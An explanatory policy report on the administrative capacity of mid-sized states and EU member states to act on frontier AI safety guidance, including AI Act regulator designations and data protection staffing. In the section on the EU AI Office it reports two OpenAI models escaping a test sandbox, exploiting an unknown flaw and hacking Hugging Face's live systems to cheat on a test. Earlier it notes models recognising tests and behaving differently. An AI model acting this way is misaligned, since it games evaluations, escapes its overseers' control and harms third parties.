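# Whether mid-sized states have the administrative capacity to act on frontier AI safety guidance

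## What the guidance asks of governments and what they need to act on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, and other companies can build it into their own products. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can do it. Their models nevertheless reach hospitals, banks, ministries and criminals in every country. Since 2023, scientists, groups of governments and the European Union have published guidance in the form of reports, codes, advisories and international statements that describe the risks or set out what someone should do about them.

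Most of the world's governments are in countries that do not build the models this guidance covers. Many of these countries are mid-sized states, which have a working administration and a significant market or regional influence, but no frontier AI developer. Much of the literature calls them "middle powers". What they can do with the guidance depends partly on their administrative capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, information and coordination a government uses to carry out its decisions.

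### Which states count as mid-sized

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a middle power, though they usually look at wealth, armed force and diplomatic weight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still gives it some leverage over how people use them. This definition puts Kenya and Nigeria in the same group as Japan and Germany. A ranking by wealth would have left out the two African states, although both are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the group.

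To apply the definition, Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in a 2025 Californian statute, which counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A jurisdiction belongs to the group if no developer with headquarters there had trained such a model by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. France and Canada are the borderline cases because the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies' models below the threshold.

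The United Kingdom is harder to classify, and Schwab and colleagues include it without explaining why. Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company, so whether the UK passes the test depends on whether a subsidiary counts as a developer in its own right. The British government also tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, which lets it examine them more closely than most of the group can.

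These cases show that the line has little to do with the quality of an administration. If Mistral trained one sufficiently large model, France would no longer count as mid-sized, but its ministries would be no better staffed. The line is also a rough proxy for a model's capability, because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without a larger training run. The definition does capture legal reach, because a mid-sized state has to deal with models from foreign companies that it cannot license or tax as it would its own.

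Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They covered twenty jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Germany, France, the European Union (counted separately from its member states), Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Canada and Australia. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and the websites of ministries and regulators. If a completed search turned up nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. A language model proposed much of the coding, the researchers checked each entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

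The dataset covers 101 laws, guidelines and strategies containing 382 relevant provisions, and records 205 cases where a provision was confirmed to be absent. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are binding law in force, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision.

The mapping's main limit for questions of capacity is that Schwab and colleagues recorded what powers a public body holds on paper, but did not measure whether it has the people, budget or skills to use them. The sample does not represent mid-sized states in general, because the researchers chose it for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read. Ireland, the Netherlands and Egypt fit the definition but are not included as states. The mapping also excludes defence and national security, so it leaves out much of what governments do about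 cyberattacks.

### The guidance and its intended readers

The broadest piece of guidance is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review published in February. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work. World leaders had asked for such a review at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

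Bengio and colleagues give policymakers a good deal of information about AI risks but deliberately make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave its population exposed. Their evidence also stops at the end of November 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

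The other two main texts do set out actions to take, but mostly for developers. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, under what they called the Hiroshima AI Process. According to Schwab and colleagues, the process was the first multilateral initiative to define its scope by how advanced a system is, where earlier principles had covered AI in general. Developers can now voluntarily publish how they manage risk through an accompanying reporting framework, and Bengio and colleagues counted at least 20 that had done so.

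The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, its binding AI law of 2024. The code covers transparency and copyright and, for the most advanced models, evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and serious incident reporting. By December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The code is soft law, meaning guidance that creates no legal duty but may shape conduct. The legal duties come from the AI Act, and the code's more detailed commitments apply only to the companies that signed it.

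The same officials also receive texts such as a guide on generative AI from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, China's 2025 AI safety framework, and a joint call that some twenty leaders issued in September 2026.

Governments have more to do under the two codes than it may seem. A developer's promise to report an incident does little good unless somebody competent receives the report, and published test results need a reader who can tell a good test from a poor one. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. A ministry in Nairobi or Santiago has no such right to their reports. The review also includes a chapter on "societal resilience", the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Much of the work of building it falls to public authorities, whether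 or not any developer cooperates.

### Four jobs for a government

The work that the guidance leaves to governments comes down to four jobs:

1. Protect the state's own systems and critical services, such as hospitals, power grids and payment networks.
2. Supervise the organisations that use AI.
3. Test models, or judge the tests that others have run.
4. Receive incident reports and act on them.

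The first job, defending against attacks, is the most familiar. Against cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues list stronger log-ins, regular searches for weak points, networks split into segments so that an intruder cannot move freely, and offline backups. Against biological attacks, they list screening of DNA orders, early detection networks and stockpiles of medicines. A government can start on nearly all of this without anything from an AI developer. However, the examples come from threats that did not involve AI, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well such measures work against attacks that use AI.

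The second job suits existing regulators, because they already know the firms. Schwab and colleagues found five instruments on AI in financial services. None is a statute, but four of them contain 15 of the mapping's 55 provisions of enforceable soft law, meaning recommendations from a body with the power to follow them up. An expert who reviewed the entry for the Emirates pointed out that the central bank's guidance note works like binding law, since a bank that ignores it could lose its licence.

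This route is limited to the regulator's existing remit. A bank supervisor can talk to banks, and the reporting rules it borrows cover data breaches, service outages and suspicious transactions. An AI failure that causes none of these may not have to be reported.

A government needs specialists for the third job. Model evaluation means testing what a model can do, including dangerous things, and how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens after release. In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable versions. Models have also become better at telling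 a test from real use. A test that finds no problems can therefore mean that the model is safe, that the testers had too little time, or that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

A government that leaves the testing to others still has to work out which of these it is looking at, and existing rules give it little help. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 allow the organisation to assess itself and 30 allow an independent assessor (some allow either). The great majority name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing. Only two call for a test of how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which is the question that matters most for weapons.

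For the fourth job, a reporting duty works only if it specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if nobody files it. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. No public body in the sample is tasked with comparing reports from different developers, so nobody would be responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in models from different developers.

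A state can do the first two jobs largely on its own authority, but the third and fourth depend far more on companies abroad. Anton Leicht, a critic of current middle-power strategy, argues that such states should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and instead govern how people use the models. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these states already do, since most of the duties they have written fall on users, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. But training fixes a model's dangerous capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and an inspector who sees one product at one bank will not find them. Leicht's advice is sound for the first two jobs, but it gives a government no way to learn that a new model has made them harder. For that, the government needs to do the third and fourth jobs, or at least have someone who can follow what others find.

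### How a warning becomes action

In management research, the standard source on absorptive capacity is Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a study of innovation in firms. It defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A company without chemists on its staff, for example, may not notice that a new chemistry paper matters.

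Zahra and George (2002) split absorptive capacity into potential and realised capacity. As Easterby-Smith, Graca and colleagues set out the model, potential capacity is the ability to find and understand knowledge (acquisition and assimilation), and realised capacity is the ability to adapt it to the organisation's circumstances and use it (transformation and exploitation). An organisation can have strong potential capacity but weak realised capacity.

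The four steps carry over to a ministry fairly well. The 2026 review, for example, warns that AI systems can find flaws in software and write malicious code. It reports that an AI agent in one competition identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use such tools. A health ministry in a mid-sized state might be responsible for some two hundred hospitals, many of them running old software.

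A health ministry receives the warning only if someone there opens the review and sees that it concerns hospitals. The review runs to about 150 pages before its glossary, nothing in its title would alert a health official, and the relevant passages are under headings on cyberattacks and resilience. If the ministry's digital unit consists of three people who are busy replacing a patient-records system, the warning goes unnoticed without anyone deciding to ignore it.

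It helps a government to have had a member on the review's advisory panel. Australia's Department of Industry, on its web page *International AI safety report 2026*, names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as the country's member, so at least one Australian public body employs someone who knew the contents before publication. Kenya, Chile and Nigeria also had nominees on the panel. Peru and South Africa are not on the list of panel members.

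Assimilating the warning means working out what the 77 percent implies for a hospital. A reader with no background in security may assume that an AI system can now break into three hospitals out of four, or may dismiss the result because a competition is not a hospital. Someone who has tested networks for a living would ask what kind of software it was, how long the agent had and what help it got. They would also know that finding a flaw is only part of an attack, that defenders can use these tools too, and that the review does not establish which side will gain more. This is Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge, and it makes weak technical skills hard to fix quickly. A ministry can hire a consultant in the week the warning arrives, but it still needs someone who can judge whether the consultant is competent.

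Transforming the warning means turning "AI speeds up the search for software flaws" into an instruction that fits these hospitals: which systems to update first, how quickly, and who pays while a scanner is out of service. Divided responsibility makes this harder. The national cybersecurity agency understands the flaws but has never seen the list of hospital equipment. Regional governments own the buildings, the data protection authority receives the breach notices, and the finance ministry controls the money. Each can reasonably wait for another to act, and each additional approval makes it less likely that all of them will arrive in time. In Zahra and George's model, whatever bridges such gaps is a social integration mechanism. In a government, that may simply be a monthly meeting where the cybersecurity agency and the health ministry compare lists.

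Acting on the warning means that hospitals install the updates and somebody checks that they have. Short staffing can get in the way again here, if a hospital's only systems administrator already works weekends or an inspectorate visits each site only every four years. Delay is also a problem. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years. If an instruction reaches hospitals eighteen months after the warning, the threat will have changed.

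Outside observers can use the split between potential and realised capacity to judge governments. A translated report, a task force or a good briefing note shows that a ministry has found and understood guidance, while a changed rule, a completed round of updates or a refused purchase shows that it has used it. Public documents contain plenty of evidence of understanding, which is easily mistaken for evidence of use.

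The theory needs one adjustment for governments. A firm can usually act on what it learns, and it loses customers if it fails to learn. A ministry may fully understand a warning but lack the legal power to respond, and if it fails to understand the warning, it may not find out until there is a serious failure, such as a hospital outage.

### When capacity is not the obstacle

A government may fail to act on the guidance because it lacks administrative capacity, legal power, political will, or access to the models. The inaction looks much the same from outside whatever the cause, so it is easy to blame capacity for all of it. A rough test of whether capacity is the obstacle is to ask whether anything would change if fifty well-qualified people joined the responsible office tomorrow.

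More resources would probably help the European AI Office. The office can demand information from developers, run its own evaluations and require developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines. Yet Schwab and colleagues, drawing on an October 2025 analysis by M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, describe it as under-resourced for its mandate, so developers may end up leading the implementation of the code that the office is supposed to oversee. This is one outside assessment, which gives no staffing figures and predates the office's first months of full enforcement. The problem it describes is still one of capacity, since the office has the legal powers but too few people to use them.

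The UK's AI Security Institute has the opposite problem of skill without legal power. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, tries to break their safeguards and measures how much they help a person do harm, which makes it one of the most skilled public bodies in this field. But it has no statutory mandate, it tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change anything. More testers would find more problems, but the institute still couldn't require companies to fix them. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the jurisdictions they studied have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

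Chile lacks the political will to require AI evaluations, and more staff at the science ministry would not produce a majority in congress. The government sent congress a bill in May 2024 that would oblige both developers and users of AI to carry out evaluations, but two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to go further in its present form. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, and one of the experts recalled that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed the government's revised text at the public hearings.

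In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive requiring the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A foreign ministry or testing institute that relied on either model lost access at once, however skilled its staff. Brookings uses the episode to argue that a state can keep its formal sovereignty and still lose practical control over systems it depends on.

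In practice, these obstacles are seldom separate, because one can produce another. A government that does not want to regulate can keep its regulator small, so a real staff shortage can result from a political choice. A government with skilled testers may also get more access to models, since a company has more reason to show a model to testers who can tell the company something new.

Statutes alone can understate a government's power over AI companies. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and the state's purchasing rules press suppliers to comply.

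## The EU's 27 states and the deadline to name AI regulators

The AI Act gave all 27 EU member states until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce it and to tell the European Commission what staff and money those authorities had. The states range from Malta, with about half a million people, to Germany, with more than 80 million, so their records allow a comparison by size that few other areas of AI policy offer. But the comparison mostly covers the naming of regulators, which is easier than supervision because a government can name a regulator without giving it any engineers.

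### What Articles 28 and 70 require

Article 28 requires each member state to have a notifying authority. The Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, or that keep a machine safe. Some of these systems must be checked by an outside testing and certification body before they go on sale. The notifying authority approves and monitors these bodies.

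Article 70 also requires a market surveillance authority, which checks that AI systems on the market comply with EU law. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the authority's powers to demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority. A state with several such authorities must choose one as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and the other states.

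According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, both kinds of authority must work independently and have adequate technical, financial and human resources. Article 70 requires them to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, and requires the state to review those needs every year. The article sets no minimum number of staff, so each government decides what is enough.

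According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, every state had to report on its authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025, including whether they were adequate, and must do so again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, where each state has one representative. The Board discusses them and may make recommendations.

Five weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, sent all the governments a reminder. The annex to his letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, contains eight questions about the authorities' legal basis and organisation. One is about how the notifying authorities will have enough competent staff. Only one sentence covers the resource report, with no template or list of figures to supply.

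The resource reports would be the best evidence on whether national AI regulators have the staff they need, but none appears to be public. Article 70 requires governments to send them to the Commission but does not require them to publish, and a government that had named no authority by August 2025 had little to report. Without the reports, outsiders can only count how many governments have named authorities. The next round is due in August 2027.

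### The counts from 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* (Kroet, 2025) warned that late appointments would leave businesses uncertain about the rules. One week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some states had still not formally designated their regulators. By mid-September, six weeks after the deadline, Euronews (2025) could name seven states with a single point of contact: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. An open letter from 31 organisations, published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, complained that almost no state had met its obligations and asked the Commission to use its powers.

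Six months later the list had grown by one state, Italy. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) counted contact points for eight of the 27 states in March 2026. The Commission's list marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) with an asterisk because their national decisions still awaited final adoption.

The Future of Life Institute used a stricter test, asking whether a state had settled both its authorities. On 17 June 2026, it found that nine states had done so, twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had none of these.

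*欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (陈, 2026), a Chinese news article about the EU leaders' first joint meeting on AI, cites the newest count, a POLITICO report of 8 November that 16 states had still not formally designated their authorities. The Commission confirmed that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen none, and that ten others had taken only provisional decisions. Eleven states therefore had a final designation fifteen months after the deadline.

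These counts disagree, which matters for anyone ranking governments. Hungary is the clearest case. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine finished states because a 2025 government decree made the minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority and the national accreditation body the notifying authority. Five months later, the Commission put Hungary among the six with none. The Commission's spring list also had blanks for Denmark, Finland and Malta, all of which the institute counts as finished.

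Accounts of Denmark's readiness also conflict. Its law naming three market surveillance authorities took effect on the day of the deadline. Yet a year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. These accounts may both be true if the 2025 law covered only part of the Act and left out the rules on labelling chatbots and manipulated images that took effect in August 2026. Either way, the count of nine ready states is probably generous, and it is based only on legal texts.

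### Infringement proceedings

The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. The process starts with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. The Commission warns late states on its page about the AI authorities that it may start this process. In 2025, *Portugal is not alone*, published by the Portuguese news outlet ECO, said the country risked sanctions. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened any cases over missing AI authorities.

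The Commission's handling of another law gives an idea of how quickly it acts. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not properly designated authorities under the EU's deforestation rules. This is the same kind of breach as failing to name AI regulators, and the Commission was strict about it. Bulgaria got a letter even though it had named an authority for every commodity except rubber. But the letters came almost three years after the deadline of 30 December 2023. On the same timetable, the first letter about AI regulators would go out in the middle of 2028.

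The European Commission says it has engaged with governments to get them to treat the AI Act as a priority, whereas it brought infringement cases over late cybersecurity rules. The obvious reason for the softer approach is that from November 2025 the Commission was itself asking lawmakers to postpone part of the Act, so suing governments for being slow would have been awkward. A finance minister with scarce money to allocate in 2025 or 2026 could safely give the AI regulator low priority.

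### Does size explain the delay?

In the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 table, the smallest EU states had the least trouble naming AI regulators. They also have the fewest lawyers and officials to spare, which suggests that naming a regulator is not mainly a question of administrative capacity.

| Population | Both authorities named | Partly ready | None named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 million | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia | Latvia, Luxembourg, Slovakia | Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia |
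| Over 7 million | Hungary, Italy | Czechia, France, Germany, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Sweden | Austria, Belgium, Greece |

Seven of the thirteen smaller states had finished naming their regulators, compared with two of the fourteen larger ones, and one of those two is Hungary, whose status is disputed. Twenty-seven cases are too few to conclude that being small helps. But France and Germany, which have some of the largest civil services in Europe, were still waiting for their parliaments, while Cyprus had finished by giving every role to its Commissioner of Communications.

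General administrative quality does not explain much either. Estonia, known for putting nearly all its public services online, had named no AI authorities in June 2026, though it had left the Commission's list of such states by November. Malta named its AI authorities quickly but is one of the four states that were nearly three years late with the deforestation rules. The same government can be early with one law and very late with another, which fits a difference in priorities better than a difference in competence.

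Article 77 of the Act also required states to list the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, which may then ask for documents about high-risk systems. All 27 had done so by June 2026, with some naming one body and others twenty. This task was easier because governments could comply by sending a letter that listed existing institutions, with no new enforcement powers, budget line or vote in parliament.

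The market surveillance authority must be able to enter premises and fine companies, and in most countries only a law can grant those powers. All nine states in the first column gave the work to bodies or ministers that already existed. Ireland and Hungary did it by government instrument, without a full act of parliament. Poland and Slovakia want to create new bodies. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, eight months before the deadline, but it had still not passed in June 2026. Czechia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden also chose existing bodies but still missed the deadline.

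Federalism probably slowed some states. Austria, Belgium and Germany are the EU's three federations, and none had finished naming regulators. Germany's implementing bill must pass both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the regional governments. But the federations were only three of the eighteen late states, which also included unitary states such as Sweden, Portugal, Greece and France.

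Having a coalition government does not explain why some states missed the deadline, because nearly every EU government is a coalition. Coalitions governed Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia when they designated their authorities. The timing of elections might explain some of the difference, since changes of government did cause delays. Germany held an early election in February 2025, and the Dutch government fell that June, two months before the deadline. Belgium's coalition agreement for 2025–2029 names the telecoms regulator as the likely main authority, but the agreement had still not become law in June 2026.

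Austria offers the strongest evidence that the problem is more than a shortage of people. It has an AI Service Desk inside its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, an advisory board of researchers and business people, a policy forum for its ministries and another for outside interests. But it has no authority with the legal power to act, and hiring more specialists for the Service Desk would not create one. In terms of absorptive capacity, Austria has built ways to acquire and discuss knowledge about AI but has not connected them to a body that can use it.

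A lack of administrative capacity cannot be ruled out as a cause of the delay in Bulgaria and Croatia, where the public record in June consisted of little more than the name of the ministry that attended a Board meeting in 2024. A small digital ministry may have nobody free to draft the bill. In June 2025 the Commission wrote to late governments asking them to describe the political and administrative circumstances holding them up. Their answers would resolve much of this uncertainty, but they are not public.

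### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Governments may also have been waiting for the law to change. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, did change it. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July.

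The regulation postpones the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation also gives states until 2 August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI systems under supervision before selling them.

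Lawmakers postponed the date partly because states were late in naming regulators, and the postponement made naming them less urgent. In the recitals, which set out a law's purpose, lawmakers cited missing technical standards and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities", and concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much to be worth it.

It is much less clear that governments delayed on purpose. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, three months after the deadline, so the proposal cannot have caused them to miss it. Governments may have anticipated it, since companies had been asking for a delay for months, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, joined them in September 2025. Waiting is a plausible explanation for delays after November 2025, because a ministry drafting its bill that winter could not know which duties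 its regulator would have to enforce, or when.

The postponement did not change the deadline for naming authorities or the parts of the Act that already needed enforcing. The Act's bans on certain uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, have applied since February 2025, and the labelling rules since August 2026. The amendment also added to the enforcement work by banning, from 2 December 2026, the sale of AI systems meant to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and of systems that foreseeably do so and have no reasonable safeguards. In a state with no market surveillance authority, no national body can yet use the Act against sellers of these systems.

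### What the AI Office supervises

Even once named, the national authorities have no direct say over frontier models. The Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and an AI system, which is a product with an interface and a use. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a model it rents from OpenAI or Google, the tool is a system, and in most cases a national authority supervises it. The European AI Office alone enforces the rules on the general-purpose model underneath.

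The July amendment gave Brussels more of the supervision. The AI Office now has exclusive charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model, which includes the best-known chatbots. It also has exclusive charge of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several fields even where one company made both model and system: products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border agencies or financial institutions.

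The office's powers to demand information, test models and restrict them became enforceable on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the office can evaluate a model even before release. For the systems the office supervises, the amendment lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, seal its offices and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

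Few people are available to use these powers. The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has other units, but this one would have to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. It has fewer than two officials for each company that has signed the EU's code of practice.

The week before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on the test they were taking. Those officials may have to deal with similar cases, and establishing what happened takes people who can read a model's logs, reconstruct an attack, and argue with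 the developer's engineers about both.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts soon asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), on a Czech business website. The site itself predicts that 36 people will enforce selectively, in response to complaints, and will not inspect companies systematically. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Some enforcement has begun, however. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

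Under the amended Act, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". Article 70 applies the same undefined word, "adequate", to the states. The allocation is subject to the EU's budget procedure, so the money still depends on the yearly negotiation between Parliament and governments. The office may recover the cost of its investigations from companies that broke the rules on AI systems. Fines in those cases go into the general EU budget.

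### What remains for the national authorities

This division spares national regulators the hardest job, which is testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The Act does not require any EU state to build its own testing team, and a country the size of Slovenia would have trouble hiring one. As a result, all 27 states depend on one small unit in Brussels for that expertise.

National authorities still supervise the products that other companies build on frontier models. A hospital's triage software or a bank's loan assessor may run on a model from California, and the national authority has to decide whether the product meets the Act's requirements. Most of that work starts in December 2027 or later. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because the model's developer will not hand over information, it can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. The office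 then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. National authorities can also consult the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, though they may have to pay for its advice.

The regulators' backgrounds vary. Ten of the 27 states have chosen, or are expected to choose, their telecoms or communications regulator as the main authority or contact point. These bodies know how to deal with large technology companies and write binding decisions, but testing a language model is new to them. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency, the only body in the Future of Life Institute's table whose main work is defence against cyberattacks. An Italian official who reads a warning about AI-driven hacking could therefore be close to both the people who supervise AI products and those who protect public networks.

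National authorities also help the AI Office investigate companies. The office can ask them to carry out inspections on its behalf, borrow their experts for its investigations with their consent, and ask for their help if a company obstructs its officials. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system the office supervises, such as a chatbot, it can send a reasoned request to investigate. The request must identify the company, the facts and the provisions at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

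Writing such a request takes some of the technical knowledge that Article 70 requires regulators to have, and nobody outside government can currently verify that they have it. An inspector has to show that a chatbot's behaviour is repeatable and comes from the product rather than from a user's trick. Four months is also long enough for a developer to replace the version in question.

Less information comes back from Brussels. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider whose system falls to the AI Office will report serious incidents to the office, which must promptly inform the authority of the state where the provider or its legal representative sits. Several American developers have their European base in Dublin, so the office would often inform Ireland first. An authority in Vilnius or Lisbon has no equivalent right to the report, although people there use the same product. It can still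 send the AI Office a request through its single point of contact. In the six states that the Commission listed in November as having no authority, nobody yet has the power to send one.

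## Data protection authorities: staffing under the GDPR and the ChatGPT cases

Governments' reports to the Commission on their AI regulators' staff and money are not public, but figures exist for the national authorities that enforce an earlier demanding EU technology law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 and limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Each country has a data protection authority that can demand documents, order a company to stop using personal data, and impose fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 52 requires each state to give its authority the people, equipment and money it needs for these tasks, a standard about as vague as the AI Act's "adequate".

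### Staff and budgets

The heads of the national data protection authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which has surveyed the authorities' resources several times. The most useful count is in what the EDPB (2023) sent to the Commission for its review of the GDPR. The authorities answered in late 2023, so their figures for 2024 are forecasts.

| Authority | Staff 2020 | Staff 2023 | Expected 2024 | Change 2020–2024 |
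|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 145 | 220 | 260 | +79% |
| Sweden | 89 | 134 | 140 | +57% |
| Netherlands | 184 | 208 | 260 | +41% |
| Poland | 254 | 264 | 344 | +35% |
| Italy | 134 | 146 | 178 | +33% |
| France | 225 | 288 | 298 | +32% |
| Hungary | 114 | 123 | 123 | +8% |

The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) draws on the same survey. Over the four years, staff grew by more than a quarter in 14 states and budgets grew by more than half in 13. Only Czechia's authority lost staff (1 percent), and only Greece's had its budget fall (15 percent).

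Some of this growth was in posts that had not been filled. The EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) counted approved posts, and the authorities' comments on the figures reveal the vacancies. Italian law provided for 200 staff, but the authority had 139. Estonia's authority could afford to fill only 16 positions and reported staff turnover above 30 percent. Italy's expected figure for 2024 may also be too high, since it implied hiring 32 people in one year when the authority had added only 12 in the previous three.

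Even with the extra people, most authorities said they were understaffed, 24 of them in 2022 and 23 in 2023. In the later survey, 57 percent told the EDPB they were not properly equipped to take part in cross-border cooperation. Regulators have an obvious reason to report shortages to anyone who might influence their budget, so outside assessments are stronger evidence. In Lithuania, justice ministry auditors concluded in 2021 that the main data protection authority needed 32 more posts, and the government gave it 14.

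The workload explains much of the shortage. The authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year between them and must deal with every one, however trivial, because a complainant can go to court if they don't. This leaves less time for investigations that authorities start themselves, which are the most likely to uncover problems users cannot see. AI may be adding to the complaints. According to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026), the supervisor of the EU's own institutions received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, and linked the rise to people's use of AI tools. It rejected most of them as inadmissible, but staff still had to read them. AI regulators, who must also take complaints from the public, could face a similar workload.

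Staff numbers are a poor guide to how much an authority does. In 2022, Estonia's authority, with 16 positions filled, issued 332 corrective decisions. The Dutch authority, with about 174 staff, issued 17. The two counts are hardly comparable, because a reprimand to a small business and a ruling against a global platform each count as one decision.

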